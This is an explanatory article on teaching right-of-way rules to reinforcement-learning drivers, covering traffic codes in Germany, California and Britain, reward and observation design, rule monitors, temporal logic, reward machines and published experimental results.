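# Traffic rules in the reward or the observation of reinforcement-learning drivers: overcaution, deadlock and transfer between priority rules

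## Right of way and how a learning driver is trained

Right of way, also called priority, is a road user's legal claim to go first where two paths cross or merge. A priority rule assigns it, either through signs at the junction or, where there are none, through a general rule of the traffic code. Human drivers study these rules in a handbook before they take a test, whereas a reinforcement-learning driver is a program that learns by trial and error in a simulator. It acts, receives a score for the result, and over many thousands of attempts comes to favour actions that score well. Unless developers build priority rules into this training in some form, there is no reason to expect the trained program to follow them.

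The difficulty is clearest at an unsignalized junction, where drivers have no working traffic light to follow. Who goes first depends on where the cars are, sometimes on when they arrived, and on which rule applies at that junction.

### Who goes first

A car is driving north towards a crossroads without traffic lights in a residential district. A second car approaches from the east, on the first car's right, and a third from the west, on its left. All three drivers mean to go straight on.

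Suppose first that the east–west street is a priority road and the northbound car faces a sign. The northbound car must wait for both of the others, and how it must wait depends on the sign. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to slow down and be ready to stop at a yield sign, and to come to a full stop at the line at a stop sign, whether or not anyone is coming. Britain's Highway Code makes the same distinction in *Using the road (159 to 203)*, which requires drivers to stop behind the solid line at a "Stop" sign but only to give way to main-road traffic at broken white lines. If the northbound car is on the priority road instead, it goes first and the other two wait.

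If the same junction were in Germany and had no signs, section 8 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), the national traffic code, would give priority to whoever comes from the right. The car from the east would go first, then the northbound car, then the car from the west. Arrival time does not matter, so a northbound driver who arrives two seconds earlier must still wait if going would endanger or materially hinder the car from the east.

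In California, the first vehicle to reach a junction without signs has the right of way, and the vehicle on the right goes first only if there is a tie. At an all-way stop, where every arm has a stop sign, each driver stops and then follows the same order. The northbound car that arrives two seconds early therefore waits in Stuttgart but goes first in Sacramento, even though every car has the same position and speed in both cases. In Britain, the Highway Code chapter *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* warns drivers to look out for unmarked junctions "where nobody has priority". When a traffic light is broken, drivers treat the junction as an all-way stop in California and as an unmarked junction in Britain.

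These rules cover more than the order in which cars go. Under the German code, a driver who has to wait must make that visible in good time, above all by approaching at moderate speed. Where something blocks the view, the driver may edge carefully into the junction until the view opens up. A left-turning driver must also let oncoming traffic through, so a car can have priority over one vehicle while having to yield to another. If a fourth car arrives from the north at the German junction, every car has another on its right, so the rule doesn't determine who goes first. A driver with priority must give it up when the traffic situation requires it, but the others may rely on this only once they have reached an understanding with that driver. People do this with a wave or a nod, but a program has to use speed and position unless its designers give it some other signal.

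### The same junction as a learning problem

Zhang, Kacem and colleagues simulated almost exactly this scene in *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, using a four-way junction under the German rule and one to ten other cars that obey it. Their set-up is small enough that every part of the method is easy to see.

Ten times a second, the program in this study receives an observation, the information it uses to choose an action. The observation contains the car's own speed, its distance to the goal and its distance to the conflict area, defined as the area enclosed by the stop lines, where the paths of different vehicles overlap. For each of the five vehicles nearest to the conflict area, it also contains a speed, a distance and a priority flag, which marks whether that vehicle has right of way over the program's car. The program then chooses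 one of three actions: drive at 5 metres per second, proceed cautiously at 1 metre per second, or brake to a standstill. Training produces the policy, the function that maps observations to actions.

The driver receives a reward, which is a single number, after each action. In its simplest version, it loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second, which encourages it to cross. For a collision, it loses 5 points plus twice the car's speed in metres per second, or 15 points at full speed. An episode is one run from the starting position, and it ends when the car reaches its goal, hits something, or times out after 60 seconds.

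The driver doesn't learn to maximise the next reward. It learns to maximise the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come in the episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that shrinks each later reward a little more. *Autonomous Driving at Unsignalized Intersections*, a review by Al-Sharman, Edes and colleagues (2023), describes γ as the setting that makes a driver far-sighted or short-sighted. Zhang and colleagues use 0.99, which would be very far-sighted with long steps, but their steps last only a tenth of a second. These two settings imply that a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one a minute away for about 0.25%.

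Their driver learns its policy through Q-learning. For a given observation, it estimates for each possible action the discounted sum of rewards the car can expect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. These estimates are worthless at first, and the program improves them after every step. It compares its old estimate with a better-informed one, made of the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation, and shifts the old estimate towards it. A neural network holds the estimates because there are far too many combinations of speeds and distances to list. Once the estimates are good, the driver takes the action with the highest value at each step.

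The following example illustrates such estimates with the published reward values and invented timings. Suppose the northbound car needs five seconds to cross, and letting the car from the right go first would take another four. Crossing at once without a crash is then worth −3.95 points, and waiting is worth −5.95. Waiting therefore scores two points lower, and whether the driver still waits depends on what else the designers have put into the reward.

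Many of the larger systems use proximal policy optimization instead of Q-learning. This method adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely while keeping each change small. Training still aims to increase the discounted sum of rewards.

### How a rule gets into the driver

Designers can teach right of way indirectly, without writing any traffic rule, by filling the simulator with cars that obey the rule and penalizing collisions heavily. A car with priority keeps coming, so the learner gets hit if it pulls out, and over time it learns to wait.

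The weakness of this route is that the driver learns to avoid crashes, which only partly overlaps with giving way. In the worked example, a crash at full speed two seconds into the crossing brings the total to about −14.1 points, so going at once is still the better choice whenever the risk of that crash is below roughly one in five. If the other car brakes in time, the learner loses no points for the violation. When Zhang and colleagues trained a driver on collisions and elapsed time alone, it reached its goal in 88.6% of 2,000 test episodes but broke the right-of-way rule in 33.3% of them. They measured this second figure, the infraction rate, with a rule monitor, a program that checks who had priority and whether the driver respected it.

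Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) report a more recent and more favourable case in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the moving traffic. The reward penalised collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration, but included nothing about stop lines. They then ran the drivers on test routes in the CARLA driving simulator and watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of these, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car had to deal with. In 24%, the car stopped to let someone pass, but before or after the sign. The other 14% were dangerous failures to stop. A good deal of yielding therefore emerged from the collision penalty alone, but stopping at empty junctions did not, and could hardly have, because it prevents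 no collisions.

A safe record doesn't establish that a driver follows the rule. In *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues (2021) reported that their simulated cars crossed junctions safely under priority to the right. To check whether the cars respected that rule, they ran a separate test in which all the cars started together at the same speed and reached the junction almost simultaneously, so that any car crossing ahead of one with higher priority was easy to identify. The cars obeyed the rule in most episodes, with slightly more infractions at the hardest junction, where they had more room to take risks.

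Designers can also put the rule into the reward, by penalising the driver for violations or rewarding it for compliance. This separates what is lawful from what is merely safe, but it has been used less than one might expect. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The traffic-rule terms were mostly basic, such as staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit. The review also favours keeping legal rules apart from safety in the reward, because the law can change with the situation while the harm of a collision doesn't. The example of Stuttgart and Sacramento supports this.

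The remaining option is to put information about right of way in the driver's observation, as signs, stop and yield lines, or a flag that directly indicates priority.

The reward defines what counts as good driving, and the observation limits which situations the driver can tell apart. Suppose two junctions have identical speeds and distances, but the northbound car has priority at one and must yield at the other. Without a flag or a sign in the observation, the policy receives the same input at both and has to treat them alike, however large the penalty for a violation. Its estimate for "go" becomes an average over junctions where going is right and junctions where it is wrong, so it will either wait at both or go at both. The map of Tartu has a similar gap. It draws yield signs and stop signs as a single type of line, so a driver that relies on it cannot tell directly where a full stop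 is compulsory. Sisask and colleagues treat all of these lines as yield lines because yield signs are much more common in the city.

If the observation includes a priority flag but the reward doesn't reflect it, the driver can see who has priority but gets no reward for respecting it. The flag may still help it predict other cars, since a car with priority is less likely to slow down, but its reason to yield is then only to avoid a crash. The reward is used only during training, whereas the policy needs its observation every time it drives. A simulator can compute the flag without error, but on a real street it has to come from maps, cameras and other sensors.

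Three failures recur in this research. Overcautious driving means waiting or slowing when the driver could safely and lawfully go. Deadlock is a standstill in which each vehicle waits for another that is also waiting. A driver that has learned one priority rule can also fail at a junction where a different rule applies.

### Where these drivers are in use

Most learning drivers have been run only in simulation. Older work on junctions typically trains one learning car among scripted ones. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used CARLA to simulate the physics of the learning car and the traffic simulator SUMO to move the other cars according to the rules. Al-Sharman and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no one had yet developed a robust decision-making scheme for real unsignalized junctions.

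Training has since grown in scale, mainly through self-play. *TerraZero* (2026), one such system, explains that self-play is attractive because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so the situations get harder without anyone designing them. Gigaflow, the 2025 system that most of this work builds on, reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. The Tartu drivers score well below Gigaflow on CARLA's test routes, but one of them trained on 630 years' worth of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor, and the team aims to put such a policy on a real car in the city. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) use self-play to train a teacher that sees exact positions, then use it to train a second policy that works from images. They vary the weights of the teacher's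 reward terms from car to car and include those weights in its observation, so that one policy can drive cautiously or aggressively on demand.

Drivers trained by self-play may not learn the official right-of-way rules, because copies of one policy can settle on any convention that keeps them from colliding. *SPACeR* (2025) lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using such drivers on real roads.

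Reinforcement learning is also used as a final training stage for models that first learned by imitating human driving. *CLEAR* (2026) applies it to a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and text and outputs waypoints for the car to drive through. A separate controller turns these into driving commands. After the imitation stage, the model practises in CARLA, where its own actions determine what it sees next. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey this stage in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and find that many of its rewards come from fixed formulas for collisions, progress and comfort. They write that such formulas are easy to compute and reproduce but often miss how road users interact, such as whether a car yields at the right moment.

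## Turning right of way into a check a simulator can run

A penalty for failing to yield and a priority flag in the observation both depend on the rule monitor, which has to check the rule many times a second. Such a monitor is hard to write because traffic rules are meant for people, who already know roughly what "yield" means. Karimi and Duggirala (2020), in *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, translated part of California's driver handbook into logic and found that it never defines yielding at a junction without signs, so they had to define it themselves as slowing down or stopping, depending on the situation.

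A driver tends to learn what its checks cover and little else. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a driving model whose reward included several rules of the UK Highway Code, each written as a separate check. When the researchers dropped the check for safe following distance and retrained the model, violations of that rule rose from 5.9% to 8.0%, while violations of the other rules barely changed. If a right-of-way check misses some kinds of violation, a driver trained on it will probably commit them.

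### From a map to a violation

Zhang and colleagues presented the monitor used for their German junction at a conference in Macau in October 2022. An earlier system also penalised its driver for not waiting, but they note that its publication didn't discuss how it defined priority or what counted as a violation. They give a short definition of their own.

The monitor starts from a high-definition map, which supplies the priority relation between the lanes at the junction. This relation has to stay fixed, so the monitor doesn't handle working traffic lights. It then draws the conflict area, bounded by the stop lines, and goes through the vehicles on lanes that have priority over the driver's own. Most of them may be too far away to matter. Vehicle i counts if

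dᵢ ≤ 30 m or dᵢ / vᵢ ≤ 3 s

where dᵢ is its straight-line distance to the conflict area and vᵢ is its speed. The monitor reports a violation if any part of the driver's car overlaps the conflict area while at least one vehicle counts.

A car on a higher-priority lane, 40 metres from the conflict area and travelling at 15 metres per second, would arrive in about 2.7 seconds, so it counts and the driver has to stay out. At 8 metres per second it would need five seconds, and it is outside the 30-metre range, so the driver may go. A car standing still 25 metres away isn't going to arrive, but it counts for as long as it stands there because it is within 30 metres. If it has broken down, the driver can't cross without a violation until someone tows it away.

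The two thresholds cover the same distance at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. Below that speed only the distance threshold matters, and above it the time threshold covers a longer distance, which is 45 metres for the car travelling at 15 metres per second.

The monitor can also report a violation for a crossing that began correctly, because it applies the test at every step the driver spends in the conflict area, not just on entry. The car doing 8 metres per second does not count at 40 metres, but it starts to count 1.25 seconds later, when it comes within 30 metres. If the driver is still crossing then, the monitor reports a violation. A driver that takes five seconds to clear the area would need that car to be more than 70 metres away at the start, a gap of almost nine seconds.

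### What distances and speeds leave out

The formula doesn't account for where the cars are going. Suppose the northbound car turns right while a car from the east drives straight on. In right-hand traffic their paths never touch, but the monitor still reports a violation because it treats everything between the stop lines as one conflict area. Karimi and Duggirala avoid this by giving each route through the junction its own curved lane and using the simulator's game engine to calculate whether two lanes overlap.

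The monitor also does not check whether the crossing endangered or hindered the other car, which is the test in the German rule. It treats a driver that crosses 29 metres ahead of another car, without making it brake, the same as one that forces an emergency stop. If the driver with priority waves the learner through, the monitor has no input for the wave, so it counts accepting the offer as a violation.

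The check also covers only the duty to wait, which is half of what right of way involves. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the source of the safety model that Zhang and colleagues use alongside their monitor, states the other half as "right of way is given, not taken". Its example is a car stuck in a junction against a red light. A driver approaching on green has priority but must still brake for the stuck car if there is enough distance. A learner that insists on its priority in such a case breaks no rule in Zhang's monitor, although it may receive a penalty for the collision.

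Despite these gaps, the monitor goes further than some much larger and newer systems. *TerraZero* reports a red-light violation when the area swept by a car crosses the stop line on red, and its stop signs require a car to stay below a threshold speed for a set time. Its other checks cover collisions, leaving the road and driving against the lane direction, but it lists none for giving way. Speed may be part of the reason, since the simulator runs 1.3 million agent-steps per second on one graphics processor and a give-way check has to compare vehicles with one another. The rule is also hard to write down. Sisask and colleagues, whose drivers evaded the red-light check by using the oncoming lane, have not found a general test yet for whether a vehicle yielded.

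### Junction rules in temporal logic

A more careful approach is to write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what holds always, at some earlier moment, or within the next second. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff did this for German junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), drawing on the traffic code, court decisions, legal commentary and advice from lawyers.

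They first give each car a number based on its sign. A car on a priority road gets 5 if it is going straight on and usually 4 if it is turning. A car with no sign gets 3, one at a yield sign 2 and one at a stop sign 1. The car with the higher number goes first, and priority to the right breaks ties. This scheme covers junctions with and without signs, including those where the priority road bends and two cars arrive from the neighbouring side roads, both facing yield signs. A separate rule makes left-turning drivers give way to oncoming traffic.

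Their stop-sign rule is a good formula to read closely. Slightly simplified, it is:

G( passing the stop line ∧ stop sign ∧ no active traffic light ⇒ O( G[0, 3 s]( line in front ∧ standstill ) ) )

The outer G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". O means "at least once before now", and the inner G, with its interval, means "throughout the following three seconds". Whenever a car passes a stop sign's stop line and no working traffic light governs the junction, the car must have stood still earlier for three continuous seconds with the line less than a metre ahead. Standing still means a speed of at most 0.1 metres per second, to allow for measurement error. Users of the formula can change the three-second duration.

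A car giving way may enter the junction only if it does not endanger a vehicle with priority. For this rule, the conflict area is defined for each pair of vehicles by the lanes they are following. While the yielding car is in that area, the priority vehicle must not be due there within one second, and the yielding car must not cause it to brake. It counts as causing braking if it is at most 15 metres ahead of the priority vehicle in that vehicle's lane while the priority vehicle decelerates by at least 1 metre per second squared. If the priority vehicle goes first, the yielding car must leave half a second before following it in.

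The temporal-logic rule can give a different result from Zhang's monitor on the same crossing. Suppose the driver enters the other car's lane when that car is 40 metres away at 15 metres per second, and leaves it 1.5 seconds later. The other car arrives about 1.2 seconds after that without braking. Zhang's monitor reports a violation because the other car was less than three seconds away. Under the temporal-logic rule, the driver has endangered nobody. The rule would also allow the driver to cross in front of the broken-down car.

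The extra precision has drawbacks. A car that brakes within those 15 metres for another reason, such as an upcoming turn, still counts as hindered. The rule also depends on the next second of traffic, which a recording includes but which hasn't yet been simulated during training. A simulator would have to apply the check a second late or base it on a prediction.

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas on recordings from two German junctions with signs. Nearly all the drivers respected priority and gave way to oncoming traffic when turning left. About 90% satisfied the stop-line rule, but most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign, so compliance was lower among those that did. Drivers who broke the rule rolled across the line at low speed, or stopped on it or just beyond it. A learner that always satisfied the formula would therefore stop more strictly than the people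 around it. The formulas assume an unobstructed view and leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers. They also don't cover how a car behaves before it reaches the junction or while it waits inside it.

A yes-or-no verdict also discards information that could help a learner. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, use a related logic in which every rule returns a number, called its robustness, for how comfortably a driver satisfies the rule or how badly it breaks it. In the crossing above, such a rule could return about 0.2 seconds to spare. They use robustness as the reward, though their rules are for German motorways and cover keeping a safe distance, not driving faster than traffic on the left, and obeying no-overtaking signs. They also considered adding robustness to the network's inputs, but calculating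 it repeatedly took too long.

Translating a traffic code by hand is slow, but software can now do much of it. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) automatically converts sections of Virginia's traffic law into temporal logic, and it captured the necessary timing in 83.9% of the sections its developers evaluated. One of those sections requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed, unless an officer directs otherwise. This is accurate enough for a first draft, but someone would still need to check the rest before using the rules in a monitor that trains a driver.

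### Rules that depend on the past

Two cars can both be moving at 1 metre per second with their front bumpers at a stop line, even though one has just stood there for three seconds and the other has not stopped. Their positions and speeds are identical, so no test of the present moment alone can tell which driver obeyed the law. The stop-sign formula needs the O to check whether the car stopped earlier.

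The problem is worse at an all-way stop, because a driver's right to go depends on what other cars did earlier. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, store the exact time at which each vehicle stopped. A car may cross once every other vehicle at the junction is standing at its own entry with a later stop time. They assume that no two stop times are equal, since those cars would block each other, and suggest a fixed ranking of the entries as a tie-breaker. Karimi and Duggirala also record arrivals as timestamped events, but follow the California rule that a tie goes to the car on the right.

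*Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025) assigns right of way by each vehicle's distance to the stop line instead of by stored arrival times, and uses Ontario's rule of priority to the right for simultaneous arrivals. Distance is a reasonable substitute for arrival time while the cars are still approaching, but once two of them have stopped at their lines, their distances are the same regardless of which arrived first.

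Waiting time can represent the history instead. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) formalises junction rules from the UK Highway Code and gives each vehicle a priority value that increases as it waits. A give-way sign lowers the value and being on the main road raises it, so that main-road traffic always goes first.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a general tool in reinforcement learning for rewards that depend on the past. It is an automaton with a few internal states, and its current state is its only memory. At each step it receives a list of the relevant facts that are true, such as "the car stopped at a junction". These facts and the current state determine the reward it gives and the state it moves to next.

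Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with a car in a residential area where the east–west streets are priority roads and the north–south streets are ordinary ones. On an ordinary road the car must stop for exactly one unit of time at each junction. On a priority road it must not stop at all. The machine has four states:

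| State | Meaning | What happens at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Driving on a priority road | Stopping leads to v₃ |
| v₁ | Driving on an ordinary road | Stopping leads to v₂; driving through leads to v₃ |
| v₂ | Stopped on an ordinary road | Turning onto a priority road leads to v₀; going straight on leads to v₁; stopping again leads to v₃ |
| v₃ | Rule broken | The machine stays here |

(The article's text has the car return to v₀ when it goes straight on from v₂. This must be a slip, because v₀ stands for the priority road.)

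A car waiting to cross from an ordinary road is in v₂, where driving on is correct, but a car that has just reached the same spot is in v₁, where driving on breaks the rule. The car earns a reward of 1 if it reaches its destination without entering v₃, and 0 otherwise.

This is a crude model of right of way because it ignores other traffic. The car has to stop at an empty junction and is then allowed to pull out in front of anyone. A car on the priority road ends up in v₃ if it stops for someone forcing their way in, even though the German code would require it to give up its priority in that case. The example covers only when to stop, and a full rule would also need a monitor to determine which vehicles are approaching.

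The learner keeps a separate set of Q-learning estimates for each state of the machine, so "drive on" can have a high value in v₂ and a low one in v₁. Xu and colleagues also had the learner work out the machine itself from the rewards. Their method found the best policy for the car within 100,000 training steps, while two comparison methods still received almost no reward after as many as two million.

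The policy needs access to the machine's state whenever it drives, as it would with a priority flag, because it could not otherwise tell v₁ from v₂. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) therefore adds the machine's state to the environment state. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines reward machines with temporal logic, so that formulas such as "a car is in front and too close" determine when the machine changes state. Both papers apply reward machines to highway driving.

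An all-way stop would need a somewhat larger machine. When the driver stops, the machine could list which of the other three arms already have a car standing at the line, plus the arm on the right if its car stops at the same time. Three arms give eight possible lists. The machine would remove each arm when its car leaves, and the driver's turn would come when the list is empty, so no clock times are needed. The machine would still depend on a monitor to detect when a car has "stopped" or "left", and a car creeping up to the line at 0.2 metres per second would never count as stopped under Maierhofer and colleagues' threshold.

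## Paying or penalising the driver

Once a rule monitor can detect violations, designers have to decide how large the penalty should be and how often to apply it. They can apply it once, when the driver breaks the rule, or at every step until the violation ends. They can also reward the driver for each step it gives way. Researchers call a reward term sparse if it arrives only on rare events and dense if it arrives at every step or almost every step. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts published driving rewards this way.

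Designers usually set the sizes of rewards and penalties, called weights, by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and corresponded with several of the teams behind them. All eight teams that described their process had chosen weights, trained a driver, and then adjusted the reward until the driving looked satisfactory. Weights found this way suit the algorithm and training time that the team used, and their effects with other algorithms or training times are unknown.

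Few published reward or penalty amounts for right of way are available to compare. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues cites only one paper that rewards compliance with it. In the more recent *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), a car loses 30 points for entering a zebra crossing without yielding to a nearby pedestrian, 40 for a collision, and 0.5 for each unit of time it takes to get across. The penalty for failing to yield therefore equals the penalty for 60 units of time.

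Sisask and colleagues draw the penalty for running a red light at random between 0 and 1 and include the value in the policy's observation. They do this to fill the simulator with drivers of different temperaments. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points, so the penalty can be as large as the reward for four waypoints for one car and close to zero for another.

### The price of a violation in seconds

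A 5-point penalty is hard to interpret without knowing what else loses the driver 5 points. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing whole journeys. If people agree that one journey is better than another, it should earn the higher total. It also helps to find the point at which two journeys earn the same. The calculations below apply this idea to the reward values that Zhang and colleagues published for their German junction, but do not appear in their article.

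On top of the 0.1 points it loses every tenth of a second, the driver in one version of the reward loses 5 points, once per episode, if it violates right of way. Without discounting, 5 points buy 50 steps, so a violation costs as much as five seconds of waiting. With the discount factor of 0.99, waiting for n steps costs

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹) = 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 5 points after about 69 steps, or 6.9 seconds.

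The driver should be willing to wait longer than that. It still has to cross after waiting, so waiting adds steps at the end of the episode, where discounting gives them less weight. If crossing takes five seconds, an immediate violation becomes the better choice only when the wait reaches about 17 seconds.

Under this formula, the total penalty for waiting also never exceeds 10 points, however long the wait lasts. The penalty for a crash at the full speed of 5 metres per second is 15 points, so standing still until the time-out scores better than a certain crash at that speed. Without discounting, the crash would score better, because the driver would lose 60 points by standing still for 60 seconds. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their comparisons because they see it as an aid to learning and not as part of the task, so the crash would rank higher by their test. Even with discounting,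 a crash at 1 metre per second scores better than waiting forever, because its penalty is only 7 points.

While the driver waits behind the stop line for a vehicle with priority, the third version of the reward gives it 0.1 points per step and suspends the time penalty. The table applies all three versions to the earlier example, in which the northbound car needs five seconds to cross and would have to wait four seconds for the car on its right. It assumes that nobody crashes and that a violation occurs at the first step.

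| Reward | Cross at once | Wait four seconds, then cross |
|---|---|---|
| No rule term | −3.95 | −5.95 |
| One-off penalty of 5 | −8.95 | −5.95 |
| Payment for waiting | −3.95 | +0.67 |

The penalty and the bonus each make waiting the better choice by at least 3 points. If only these values mattered, both drivers should have learned to give way.

### What the three drivers learned

Zhang and colleagues trained one driver on each version using a double deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning with a second neural network that helps keep the value estimates from becoming too high. They trained each driver for 20,000 episodes in the CARLA and SUMO simulation of the German junction, then tested it over 2,000 episodes. Success means reaching the goal in time without a collision, so a driver can succeed and still break the rule.

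| Driver | Success | Collisions | Infractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule term | 88.6% | 10.9% | 33.3% |
| One-off penalty of 5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Payment for waiting | 97.1% | 2.9% | 9.6% |

Penalising the driver removed only about a fifth of the infractions, while rewarding it removed more than two thirds. The rewarded driver also crashed least, which makes sense at a junction where the other cars rely on their priority.

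The penalty probably had a weak effect because it was too rare among individual steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the low number of episodes in which the penalty occurred, but that can't be the whole explanation. The driver was still breaking the rule in more than a quarter of episodes at the end, and each of those would have carried a penalty in training. The program learns from batches of 64 steps drawn from a memory of the latest 5,000. If an episode lasts 100 steps and a third of episodes include a violation, only about 17 of those 5,000 steps contain the penalty. The program replays surprising steps more often, which helps, but it still has to pass the penalty back through its estimates to the moment when the driver should have braked.

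The monitor may have made this harder, because it can report a violation after a lawful entry, so the same decision to go is sometimes penalised and sometimes not. The positive reward, by contrast, arrives while the driver is stopped at the line and has to choose between waiting and going.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. Unlike the penalty, the reward for giving way is positive, grows with the length of the wait and suspends the time penalty, so a step of waiting improves by 0.2 points in total. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a penalty for every step of a violation, or a single reward for having given way. Their result is good evidence that this reward works better than this penalty, but weaker evidence about dense and sparse rewards in general.

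### The driver that waited until time-out

The rewarded driver took much longer to learn. After about 6,000 episodes, it began to respect priority, but its success rate fell because it often waited until the episode timed out. The rate only started to recover after about 14,000 episodes. In the test, its success and collision rates add up to 100%, so it no longer timed out.

The same reward values can explain this detour. Suppose the driver stops for the car on its right, is rewarded for four seconds of standing still, and then never moves again. Its total is about −3.4 points, slightly better than the −3.95 it would get for crossing at once without giving way. Learning to stop therefore improves the driver's total even before it learns when to leave. Learning to go once the other car has passed raises the total to +0.67. Zhang and colleagues might have seen much less of this phase if they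 had ended the reward for standing still after a few seconds, but they did not try this.

The effect of a reward for waiting also depends heavily on its exact condition. The condition printed in the article is that the monitor reports no violation, which would also be true at an empty junction. The accompanying explanation limits the reward to waiting for vehicles with priority. This limit is essential because without it, a driver earning 0.1 points per step at an empty junction could collect almost 10 points by never moving, more than any crossing would earn. Even with the limit, a driver waiting for the broken-down car from the previous section would keep earning points until the time-out.

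*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) identified a loophole in the reward of Roach, a popular earlier driver for CARLA. That reward pays the driver for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some drivers learned to wait through the green phase for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this during training, but the fully trained drivers still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably because this made them more likely to meet a red one.

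Knox and colleagues would class both reward terms as reward shaping, which rewards behaviour that usually leads to good driving rather than the outcome itself. They found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. Shaping can speed up learning but also change which policy is best, and a designer who sees only the faster learning may not notice the change. They recommend writing down the true reward separately and either using a shaping method that provably preserves the best policy or phasing the shaping out during training. For right of way, the true reward might be a penalty for violations, with the shaping term as a temporary aid.

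### Adding a safety penalty

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the rewarded driver a safety checker. It uses the distance rules of responsibility-sensitive safety, the formal safety model introduced earlier, to detect dangerous situations. If the driver doesn't brake in one, the checker can deduct 0.1 points for that step or override the driver and brake. They trained one driver with the deduction, one with the override and one with both, again for 20,000 episodes.

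With the deduction alone, infractions rose from 9.6% to 28.2%, collisions rose from 2.9% to 11.7%, and success fell to 88.2%. This driver crashed slightly more often than the one with no rule term.

Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to cars that had already passed the stop line. Such a car can no longer earn the reward and loses points for every step it drives in danger, so it hurries to clear the junction. Braking would stop the safety deduction, but the ordinary time penalty would continue. Suppose the driver needs two more seconds to clear the junction, but stopping for the other car would first take four seconds. Before discounting, hurrying loses 0.2 points per step for 20 steps, or 4 points, while stopping and then leaving loses 0.1 points per step for 60 steps, or 6 points. Unless the driver expects a crash, it therefore loses fewer points by hurrying.

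Forced braking made hurrying impossible. The driver with the override alone had no collisions in 2,000 test episodes, an infraction rate of 4.5% and a success rate of 96.4%. It was also more hesitant, and 3.6% of its episodes timed out. The driver with both the override and the deduction did best, with no collisions, 2.6% infractions, 98.6% success and 1.4% time-outs. The deduction probably helped here because the driver could no longer avoid it by speeding up and had to stay out of dangerous situations instead.

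The checker continued to brake during the test, so the absence of collisions is a result of the policy and the override together and doesn't show how the policy would drive alone. All three drivers also received the reward for waiting. Without a driver that had forced braking but no such reward, one can't tell how much of the low infraction rate came from the reward rather than the forced braking.

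### Are dense rewards better?

Zhang and colleagues took the idea of a dense reward from *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues, 2020), which used the same three actions at junctions with obstructed views. Its sparse reward gave 1 point for a completed crossing and −2 for a collision, with almost no penalty for time. Its dense reward was based on a worst case at each step. The driver lost points unless it could still stop at the line, or could clear the other car's path at least three seconds before that car would arrive if it accelerated fully. A smaller term rewarded speed.

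Both drivers reached high success rates, but the one with the sparse reward was less stable during training. It also tended to drive fast towards a junction with a poor view and then stop suddenly, whereas the dense-reward driver slowed down. This supports dense rewards, but besides being frequent, the dense term contained a forecast of what other cars might do. The sparse-reward driver had to work this out from its collisions.

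Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, found a similar benefit at unsignalized junctions in CARLA. When they added a dense risk term to the reward, collisions fell from 35.5% to 19.6% in their lightest test traffic and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the heaviest. But the driver left the road more often, with the rate rising from 0.2% to 7.3% of episodes in the lightest traffic. The team did not penalise time-outs, because a driver may have to wait a long time for others to pass. Their traffic-rule term deducts 1 point for each step of a violation, the same amount the driver gains for progress in a step at top speed. It covers rules such as speed limits and red lights but does not cover yielding.

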